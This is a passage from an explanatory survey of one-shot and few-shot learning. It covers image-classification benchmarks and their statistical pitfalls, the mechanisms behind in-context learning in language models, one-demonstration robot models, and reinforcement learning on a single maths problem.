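Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, estimated the spread behind published miniImageNet scores and found it so large that progress "may be less significant than it seems" from the averages alone. A two-point improvement in the average can be real, but it matters less to a single user than chance variation between tasks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) adds that benchmarks neglect the problem of estimating accuracy on one particular task from its support set, which is what such a user needs to do.

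### Reused images and fixed classes

The usual confidence interval is often too narrow, even for average accuracy. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that the formula assumes independent tasks, whereas researchers normally reuse the same images across tasks. For example, one texture dataset has 840 test images. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class needs 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average.

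When Lafargue and colleagues used each image only once, they could build only about eight texture tasks. One method's interval widened from ± 0.52 to ± 4.50 points on textures and from ± 0.28 to ± 1.88 on birds. The narrow interval covers repeating the experiment with the same images. The wide one also allows for new images from the same source, which is closer to what a user needs to know. Reuse matters little for very large collections. With 7.7 million sketches, using each image once allowed far more tasks and narrowed the interval.

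Comparing two methods on identical tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In one comparison on traffic signs, the two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675. If both methods vary equally, this makes the interval for their difference about 43% narrower. Across 135 comparisons without reused images, Lafargue and colleagues found a clear winner in 94 with this kind of paired test, compared with 57 when they checked whether the intervals overlapped. In one case the paired test reversed a result that had looked statistically significant with reused images.

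A benchmark score also depends on which novel classes are in the test. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (2021) tested a prototypical network on repeated random draws of 20 novel classes. Across draws, the standard deviation of its average accuracy was 2.5 points when the network was trained on miniImageNet and 3.1 when it was trained on tieredImageNet. A benchmark with one fixed set of 20 novel classes doesn't show this variation. According to *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023), some newer benchmarks provide several divisions of the data and encourage researchers to repeat the training as well as the test.

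### Omniglot and its changing test

Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters used to develop the stroke model, contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In the original test, a learner sees one drawing of a new character and must pick out another drawing of it from drawings of 20 characters in the same alphabet. The learner can study 964 characters from 30 other alphabets beforehand.

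People got at most 4.5% of these questions wrong. Lake and colleagues say "at most" because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The stroke model got 3.3% wrong.

Vinyals and colleagues introduced an easier version in 2016. The candidates came from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and models could train on more alphabets. The researchers also counted each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters, which quadrupled the number of classes. Most later work on neural networks used this version. Matching networks had an error rate of 6.2%, MAML 4.2% and prototypical networks 4.0%.

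The last two figures are below the 4.5% for people, so neural networks seemed to have caught up. To check, Lake and colleagues trained a prototypical network for the original test as well.

| Candidates in the test | Alphabets available beforehand | Classes available beforehand | Prototypical network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets | 40, with rotations | 4,800 | 4.0% |
| Same alphabet | 30, with rotations | 3,856 | 6.0% |
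| Same alphabet | 30 | 964 | 13.7% |
| Same alphabet | 5 | 146 | 30.1% |

The network made at least three times as many errors as people did on the same test. When both models had only five alphabets to learn from beforehand, the network's error rate rose far more than the stroke model's.

Most of the difference between the 13.7% and 4.0% error rates came from extra training. Adding rotated characters reduced errors to 6.0% without changing the test, although the network also trained on harder episodes, with 60 characters instead of 20. Mixing the alphabets and adding ten more accounted for the last two percentage points. All four rows are "20-way one-shot" results, in which the network received one example of each new character. Scores are therefore comparable only if the candidates and the earlier training data are the same.

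Neural networks later passed the original test. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network to compare corresponding parts of two characters. With 30 alphabets and no rotations, its error rate was 2.5%. It made no errors when it labelled the 20 queries together, using the fact that each belonged to a different character, but this also changes the test, and someone with a single character to identify would not have that information. With five alphabets and no rotations, the error rate was 21% when the network labelled queries separately.

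Classification was only one of five tasks that Lake and colleagues set. The others were to work out how someone drew a character, draw new examples of it, invent characters for a given alphabet and invent characters freely. In 2019 they reported that no new system had attempted all five.

### miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and Meta-Dataset

Vinyals and colleagues created miniImageNet from 60,000 colour photographs, each 84 pixels square, with 600 in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They used 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. Researchers later settled on 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing, but Dhillon and colleagues list papers that also trained on the 16 classes, used full-sized photographs or switched to a larger network. In Dhillon and colleagues' own tests, training on the 16 extra classes raised one-shot accuracy from 57.7% to 59.6%.

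The best 5-way one-shot score at the benchmark's launch was 46.6%. In *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification*, Miao, Talavera and colleagues (2026) report 77.7%. Their system estimates how far away each part of a picture is, which helps it separate the object from the background. A simpler version of their network scored 30.5% without pretraining. Pretraining on ordinary images of the base classes, without labels, raised this to 69.1%, and adding depth during pretraining raised it to 73.9%. The later training and matching steps added about four points. The classifier was trained only on the base classes, but the depth estimates came from a separate network trained on large outside collections.

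*MetaLab* (Qi, Liu and Qiu, 2025) reports a far higher score, 98.3% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 15 queries, but it is not comparable with the scores above. The network processes the support photographs and all the queries together, so information can pass from one query to another. Each episode also contains the same number of queries from every class, which such a network might exploit. The result is therefore poor evidence of how the system would handle a single new photograph.

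Vinyals and colleagues chose miniImageNet's classes at random, so a novel class can have close relatives among the base classes. The tieredImageNet benchmark is designed to limit this. It groups classes into broad categories, excludes any class that belongs to more than one, and reserves whole categories for testing (*Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, 2018). Some test categories, such as working dogs, still resemble the training categories, while others, such as geological formations, are quite different. The benchmark has 779,165 images in 608 classes (*Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization*, 2018). Of its 34 categories, 20 (351 classes) are for training, 6 (97 classes) for choosing settings and 8 (160 classes) for testing.

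Early one-shot scores on tieredImageNet were 51.7% for MAML and 53.3% for prototypical networks, and Miao and colleagues' system reached 80.1%. All three scores are slightly higher than the same methods' miniImageNet scores, even though tieredImageNet's novel classes are meant to be less familiar. This is probably because tieredImageNet has more than five times as many base classes.

Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) created *Meta-Dataset* to provide larger and more realistic tests. It combines ten image collections: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and everyday scenes. According to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021), researchers can train a model on parts of the first eight collections or on ImageNet alone. If they use the eight, traffic signs and everyday scenes remain entirely unseen during training,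 as do three collections that researchers added later. They test the model on 600 tasks per collection, with varying numbers of classes and examples.

Average scores on Meta-Dataset depend heavily on what pretraining is allowed. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports results on a simplified version with five classes and five examples of each. A small prototypical network trained on miniImageNet scored 51.4%, while CLIP scored 90.3% after all its weights were adjusted to each task.

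### Ordinary pretraining as a competitor

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups asked whether scores were rising because of better few-shot methods or just better embeddings. They usually compared the few-shot methods with plain transfer from the base classes.

Chen and colleagues found that earlier papers had underestimated this baseline because they trained it without standard variations of the images, such as crops, flips and colour changes. Adding these variations raised its one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 36.4% to 42.1%. With deeper networks, the gaps between methods on bird images became much smaller.

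Chen and colleagues also trained networks on miniImageNet and tested them on birds, with five examples per class. The plain baseline scored 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0%, relation networks 57.7%, matching networks 53.1% and MAML 51.3%. Matching networks and MAML improved considerably when they were allowed to adapt for longer, so part of the gap came from stopping adaptation too early.

Dhillon and colleagues pretrained a large network conventionally, then adjusted all its weights to each support set. In one-shot tests, it scored 57.7% on miniImageNet and 66.6% on tieredImageNet, compared with 62.6% and 66.0% for MetaOptNet, the leading meta-learning method. It beat every earlier method only when it also adapted to the unlabelled queries, which raised its scores to 65.7% and 73.3%. This version was about 300 times slower than a prototypical network, and it would have much less unlabelled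 data to adapt to if there were only one query. Dhillon and colleagues said they weren't proposing it as the right way to do few-shot learning.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, made a stronger case without using the queries. They froze the pretrained network and fitted only a linear classifier to the support set. This scored 62.0% on miniImageNet, within the margin of error of MetaOptNet, and 69.7% on tieredImageNet, almost four points above MetaOptNet. Training a second, identical network to reproduce both the first one's predictions and the correct labels raised the scores to 64.8% and 71.5%.

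Luo and colleagues tested many combinations of training and adaptation on Meta-Dataset. They left out its ImageNet tasks because some of the models had trained on those classes. The table gives average accuracy with five classes and five examples of each.

| Training method | Training data | Network | Nearest class average | All weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | miniImageNet | 4 layers | 51.4% | 60.9% |
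| Ordinary classification | miniImageNet | 4 layers | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Prototypical network | miniImageNet | 12 layers | 63.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary classification | miniImageNet | 12 layers | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| FEAT (meta-learning) | miniImageNet | 12 layers | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| Prototypical network | ImageNet | 50 layers | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary classification | ImageNet | 50 layers | 79.0% | 84.9% |
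| CLIP | 400 million images with text | Transformer | 83.0% | 90.3% |

Ordinary classification beat prototypical training in every matched pair. With the nearest-average rule, the gap was more than ten points when both used ImageNet. FEAT, a meta-learning method, beat ordinary classification by about two points with the same data and network, so meta-learning can still help, but a larger network and more data made a much bigger difference.

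The number of base classes used in training seems particularly important. Luo and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as they added base classes, following a power law, but adding images per class did not have this effect. Dhillon and colleagues pretrained on 7,491 classes and reached 87.2% accuracy in 5-way one-shot tests on rarer ImageNet classes, without adjusting the pretrained weights. The high accuracy is probably due partly to easier tasks, because five classes drawn from a pool of 13,007 will often be very different from one another. Accuracy was 40.6% when the model had to choose among 160 classes.

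There are two main replies to the case for plain pretraining. The first is that further training on episodes can improve a pretrained classifier, as Chen and colleagues found in *Meta-Baseline*. However, performance on novel classes can start to decline during this training, and it also did so when they used 800 ImageNet classes. The second is that simple classifiers on frozen features can fall behind other methods on unfamiliar kinds of images. On an extended Meta-Dataset, Xu and colleagues found that well-known classifiers of this type did substantially worse than methods that adapt the network itself, and worse than their own method for frozen networks.

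It is less clear how much of the network to adapt. Luo and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights worked best, even with one example per class. Lafargue and colleagues compared adjusting all the weights with two classifiers that use the same features but need less computation. They used five examples per class, without reusing images. Adjusting all the weights was significantly better in only 4 of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in 14. They note that the result depends on the settings used to adjust the weights.

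### When the novel classes are not new

The miniImageNet and tieredImageNet rules keep base and novel classes apart, but this separation no longer holds once a model has trained on data from outside the benchmark. Luo and colleagues could remove ImageNet from the test because they knew which classes it contained. Overlap with CLIP's 400 million captioned images is much harder to rule out, and those images probably include many of the birds, flowers and aircraft that count as new in Meta-Dataset.

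*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) argues that the standard tests don't measure how well CLIP generalises to unseen classes, because its performance on a class partly reflects earlier exposure to it. The paper calls these tests "partially transductive". It proposes using an unlearning method to make the model forget the test collection before giving it the few labelled examples. This could turn any collection into a test of new classes.

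It is difficult for the unlearning method to remove knowledge of the test classes while keeping most of the model's other knowledge. If it removes too little, the score will still be too high. If it also damages general abilities, such as recognising wings or beaks, the score will underestimate how well the model would do for a user whose new classes have those features.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues raise a similar objection to pretraining on other classes from the same collection. In that case, though, the novel classes are new to the model, whereas CLIP may already have been trained on them.

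Whether overlap between the training pictures and a benchmark's test classes makes the score misleading depends on what the user wants to identify. Someone identifying five common bird species benefits if the network has already seen thousands of pictures of them, and a benchmark with the same overlap may give a fair idea of the accuracy to expect. The same score could be far too optimistic for a newly designed machine part or an undescribed species, because no earlier pictures of it exist.

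## Giving one example to a pretrained model without retraining

A large language model can learn a task from an example in its input, or prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "cheese → fromage, bread →", it will probably continue with "pain", although nobody has mentioned French or changed its weights. The prompt contains both the support set and the query. Transformers such as GEOM work the same way, but their designers trained them on thousands of small tasks built to teach this. A language model is pretrained mostly to predict the next piece of text, so it is less obvious why it should learn from examples.

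### One example in GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020, made in-context learning widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with an instruction alone, with one example added, and with many examples, usually 10 to 100.

| Task | No example | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
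| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Multiple-choice word analogies | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Giving GPT-3 one example raised its score on trivia questions by less than four points. The example can show the model what an answer should look like, but the model still has to answer the next question from what it learned in pretraining.

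One example helped most on the symbol task, in which GPT-3 had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". Its accuracy rose more than fivefold. Brown and colleagues took results like this as a sign that the model learns such tasks from its input, because it could rarely do them without examples and its training text is unlikely to contain them. But GPT-3 may already have been able to strip out symbols and have needed the example only to understand the instruction. Examples did not help with words spelled backwards, where accuracy stayed below 1% even with 100 examples. Reversing the letters was probably hard because GPT-3 receives text in chunks that are often whole words, and adding examples does not change how the text is split.

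Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognises tasks it learned in training. They suggested that tasks fall along a spectrum between the two. For instance, the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas using a made-up word after seeing one definition seems closer to new learning.

### Copying what came next

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. The first head records, at each token, the preceding token. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "wug" was followed by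 "bird" earlier in the text, the next "wug" makes "bird" more likely.

This works for any pair of tokens, including invented words, after a single earlier appearance. Labelling a new photograph or sentence is harder because the query is never an exact copy of the example. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some heads do a looser version, finding something similar to the current token and copying what followed it. This would amount to nearest-neighbour comparison in a learned space.

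Olsson and colleagues tested the idea by following 34 transformers through training and switching off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became sharply better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use context. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence.

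They also measured in-context learning in an unusual way, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can do better on this measure by keeping track of names and topics, without learning any task from examples. This difference between the measure and learning from examples became important when researchers had a rival explanation to test.

### Compressing the examples into a vector

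Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often compresses its examples into a single list of numbers, called a task vector, that guides its response to the query. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes how to extract one. Researchers run the model on prompts with examples and record its internal state at the last token before the answer. They then give it a query with no examples and insert the recorded vector at the same point. If the model performs the task, the vector must have contained the information needed to do so. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard: the model must perform nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than it does with neither the vector nor the examples.

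The extraction in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used 100 prompts with 60 examples each, or 6,000 examples, so it doesn't show that one example would produce an equally clean vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, a vector from a single example probably reflects that example's peculiarities as well as the task, as a one-shot prototype does.

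Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the heads that carry task vectors, they shuffled the labels in a prompt's examples, then restored one head's usual output for the task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Few of these heads were also induction heads. Switching off the task-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models above a billion parameters, switching off only the induction heads that didn't also carry task vectors reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads.

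By Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than the heads that carry task vectors in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two groups of researchers had therefore been explaining partly different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many task-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, but that none change in the other direction, so learning to copy may help models develop the more general mechanism.

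Induction heads still seem essential when the task is to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before.

A single vector may also be too simple a description of how a model represents the task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) replaced a model's internal state at one position and never got it to switch tasks in any of its 28 layers, even though they could read the task from those positions with 100% accuracy. When they replaced the state at every example's output at once, up to 96% of attempts succeeded. A prompt with examples may hold copies of the task in several places. That could explain the results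 of both experiments, since an empty prompt has no other copies to interfere with an inserted vector.

### Working out which task is meant

A third account describes what the model computes without saying which parts do it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject and format. To predict its next word well, a model must infer what kind of document it is reading. A prompt with examples triggers the same inference:

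p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept here is a hidden property of the text, such as "short biographies that give a name and then a nationality". The model averages the predictions of all the concepts it has learned, weighting each concept by how well it fits the prompt. Li and colleagues' constellation program averaged over models of an object in the same way.

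Suppose that, after pretraining, a model gives "country, then capital" four times the probability of "country, then largest city". The example "France → Paris" fits both, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and for Canada the model gives Ottawa 80% and Toronto 20%. A user who wants the largest city could correctly give either "France → Paris" or "Turkey → Istanbul", but only the second rules out capitals and makes Toronto the answer.

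The evidence from each example multiplies the odds that a concept is the right one. If the wrong concept starts out nine times as likely as the right one, and each example is four times as probable under the right one, the right concept has a probability of 31% after one example, 64% after two and 99% after five. Xie and colleagues proved that if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows without limit, but this result guarantees nothing about predictions made after one example.

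Researchers tested the idea by training models on artificial text in which each document followed one of several hidden sets of rules. Both transformers and an older type of network could then learn from examples in their input without retraining, and this ability depended on those hidden rules being in the training data. Accuracy rose with more examples and also with longer ones, because an input is evidence about the task even without its label.

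The proof assumes that the right concept is already in the family the model learned in pretraining, so the example can only select a concept from that family. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled types of function that were absent from pretraining, so the assumption may be stricter than necessary. Real language models may not be fully Bayesian either. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average after it adds its own guesses to the data, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break this rule.

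### Gradient descent without changing the weights

A fourth account holds that the transformer carries out a learning procedure while it processes the prompt. The straight line y = wx shows how this could work. Suppose w starts at 0, the loss is the squared error and the step size is 0.5. One gradient step on an example (x₁, y₁) moves w to x₁y₁. The prediction for a query q is then

(x₁y₁) × q = y₁ × (x₁q)

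The left side describes a model that has updated its weight, while the right side describes a calculation an attention head can do with all its weights fixed. The head compares the query with the example by multiplying their inputs, then uses the result to scale the example's output. For the example (1, 2) and a query of 3, both sides give 6, which is correct for a slope of 2. The head would also overshoot whenever the gradient step does, such as for an example at x = 2.

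*Context Collapse* (2026) credits Ekin Akyürek and colleagues with showing that transformers can simulate gradient descent. *AutoElicit* describes experiments in which trained transformers made nearly the same predictions as models fitted by gradient descent. Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT models do something similar with text.

The evidence that transformers implement gradient descent is much better for small transformers trained on numerical problems than for language models. Different learning methods often give the same answer when fitting a straight line, so matching predictions don't prove that the transformer follows the steps of gradient descent. The exact equality above also leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention heads apply. It seems safer to say that transformers can implement gradient descent than that language models normally do.

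### What the example adds

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use the examples in a prompt to produce an answer. Each prompt contained sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models could not have learned that pairing in pretraining, so they had to learn it from the prompt.

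In the model studied most closely, about 20 heads in the middle layers store, at each label, what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches the query, about 90 heads in later layers copy the labels whose stored kind matches the query's. This is close to a matching network's weighted vote. Another 24 heads reduce the influence of the most recent label, which would otherwise be too strong.

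With one example per class, the models gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two examples per class and 96% for six. Accuracy was this low because, until some label in the prompt has appeared twice, the later heads direct most of their attention to the first word of the prompt and copy nothing useful. If other labels repeat, the models correctly retrieve even a label that appears only once, so the information from a single example is available to them. When Gao and Gao artificially added the internal signal for "a label has repeated", the model's preference for the right label increased.

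The gate makes sense for ordinary text, where copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. But not all models have it. Without a repeated label, one of the other models still answered with some label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for the main model.

The prompt could attach a new name to a distinction the models already made, but could not create the distinction. The models never learned some distinctions, such as a rule based on the third letter of a word, however many examples they saw. They did not represent this rule in a form the later heads could use. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing information into the model's memory by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%.

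The ordinary meanings of familiar labels also influence a model's answers. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the examples mainly conveyed the format, the type of input and the possible answers. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), smaller models often ignore deliberately swapped labels. Gao and Gao measured the influence of the examples separately from that of the labels' ordinary meanings by labelling sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal". The two influences were about equally strong, so they nearly cancelled out.

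These experiments suggest that "teaching" and "selecting" each describe part of what the example does. The model learns the link between "foo" and pleasant sentences from the prompt, but its ability to tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones comes from pretraining. Most of the models studied are small by current standards, though, and larger ones may form new distinctions more readily.

### The training data that encourage it

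Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which properties of the training data produce in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, then tested them on new characters whose labels appeared only in the input. In-context learning was stronger when the training data included many rare characters, and when the data were bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a long while.

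Natural text has both properties. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one news story and almost nowhere else, so looking back through the story helps a model much more than storing facts about that person in its weights. For common words, storing information in the weights is more useful. Chan and colleagues found that a transformer could do both when trained on a mixture of a few very common classes and many rare ones.

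Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied when small transformers rely on memorised patterns and when they infer the pattern from the input. Each training sequence came from one of K random processes, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. When K was small, the transformer memorised all the processes and used the input to identify which one had generated it. When K was large, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for processes that were not in the training data. At intermediate values of K, some transformers first learned this general method and later switched to memorisation.

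A model needs less data to recognise a task it has memorised than to work out a new one. The model that does best with a very short input, such as a single example, may therefore be one that has memorised the possible tasks, and its method fails on any others. Testing it only on familiar tasks would not reveal this failure.

Long inputs make copying harder to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that the training time for an induction head to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

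### Working out new rules from a few grids

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark is a harder test of learning from examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a model can rarely solve one just by recalling a rule from training.

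In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 3% on the benchmark. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

GPT-3 had to start its answer straight after reading the prompt. Recent models can reason at length first, which lets them propose a rule, check it against every example and try another if it fails. This probably accounts for much of the improvement. Checking is less useful with one example, because many wrong rules would fit it.

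The puzzles do not show how much a model learned beforehand, because they combine familiar ideas such as counting, symmetry and moving objects, and developers can train models on similar puzzles. But a model that solves nearly all of them can evidently combine known ideas into rules it has not seen. "Selecting a task from pretraining" describes this poorly, unless the list of tasks includes every possible combination.

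### Robots that watch a task once

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* traces teaching robots by demonstration to a 1954 patent for the Unimate, an industrial arm that a person taught by guiding it through a movement. In 2017, Yan Duan and colleagues trained a network to stack blocks in a new arrangement after one demonstration, and Finn and colleagues used MAML to teach robots from a single video. Both systems learned new variations within narrow families of tasks.

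GEN-1.5, a general robot model that Generalist AI announced in August 2026, takes in video and other sensor readings and produces movements. Its input holds 30 seconds of experience. A user fills part of this with one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, recorded with a pair of handheld grippers or by the robot itself, and the robot then attempts the task with no change to the model's weights. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average.

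Generalist AI also tried ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, which raised average success to 83%. The gain comes from more data as well as from changing the weights. The company describes skills from a single demonstration as more brittle than those from fine-tuning, although the robot could recover from some mistakes. After seeing one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot also did both in a row and supplied the movements in between.

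The ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges existing knowledge, and compares it to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That interpretation fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that MAML mostly reuses features. But the size of the change is weak evidence by itself, because small coordinated changes to many weights can greatly alter what a network does.

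It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist AI did not deliberately add them to the training data, but it chose them without regard to what the data already contained. It reports no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, which would help show how much the example contributed. The company suggests that the ability may have appeared without special training because physical work is bursty in the same way as text, or because its repetitive cycles teach the model to continue a pattern.

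Existing robot models did poorly on unfamiliar tasks in a 2025 benchmark. Zhou, Ye and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, let models train on 18 simulated tasks and tested them on 23 others without any demonstration. The best existing model succeeded 17.5% of the time, and each one failed completely on at least eight tasks.

Zhou and colleagues did better with an ordinary language model. They gave it 18 demonstrations of the most relevant training tasks, written as text that listed the positions of objects and the robot's gripper, and it output a list of gripper positions for the new task. This succeeded 30.1% of the time, or 25.2% when they chose the demonstrations at random. On tasks that shared no objects or movements with the training tasks, it succeeded 20.3% of the time. The simulator supplied the exact positions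 of objects, which a real robot would have to estimate.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, describes a robot model that works from one video of a person doing the task. To train S1 to do this, Skild AI specified each training task only through a demonstration, often from a different scene or viewpoint. The tasks can last up to ten minutes and include potting a plant and making pancakes.

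To measure what the video adds, Skild AI trained two versions of its model on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that follows a video and one that follows a written instruction. On unseen tasks, the video version completed 66% of steps and the instruction version completed 9%. The company estimates that the instruction version would need further training on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match what the video version does with a single video. After training on 2,000 demonstrations, the instruction version completed 86% of steps.

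The 66% is an average over individual steps, and people stepped in after failures so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete a ten-step task without help less than 2% of the time. The 66% therefore can't be compared with GEN-1.5's 59%, which is for whole but much shorter tasks.

Skild AI's comparison is still good evidence that a demonstration can do more than indicate which task to do. Both versions had the same pretraining, so if the demonstration only selected an existing skill, both should have been able to use that skill, unless the written instruction was too vague to identify it. *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, as saying that after S1 flipped a pancake, staff searched all their training data for any example of flipping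 and found none. If the search was thorough, the movement came from the video. The robot could already handle objects and translate a person's movements into its own.

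## Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Developers can also use one example to change a language model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. In mathematics, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known answer, so the example needs only a problem and its answer, without a worked solution.

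In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on one maths problem, repeated thousands of times. The model's score on a test of 500 other problems roughly doubled.

### Learning from right and wrong attempts

Wang and colleagues mainly used a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of eight attempts at a problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. It then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

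advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If seven are right, each right attempt has about 0.4 and the wrong one has about −2.6. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

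A problem is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a controlled study in which this kind of training worked best on problems that were neither already solved nor impossible.

Wang and colleagues also added an entropy term, which encourages variety. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words instead of strongly favouring one.

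### The sail problem

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was pretrained on extra mathematics. One of the training problems was about wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model had to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

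The first set of figures gives a constant of 1/256, so the cube of the unknown speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7. The reference answer was 12.8, so the program rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Before training, the model gave that answer in 6.3% of attempts and 12.7 in 57.8%. Correcting the reference answer to 12.7 made little difference to the results.

Training on this problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average over six maths tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem instead gave slightly better results, 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both of these gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Wang and colleagues took each result from the stage of training with the best average on the same six tests, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high.

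The researchers found the sail problem by training on all 1,209 problems, then ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. But a careful choice wasn't essential. They tried 14 problems one at a time, and training on 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong reference answer and one was so hard that the model hardly ever received a reward.

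Training on the geometry problem also raised accuracy in other subjects, from 37.1% to 89.5% in algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% in number theory.

### Improvement after the problem was solved

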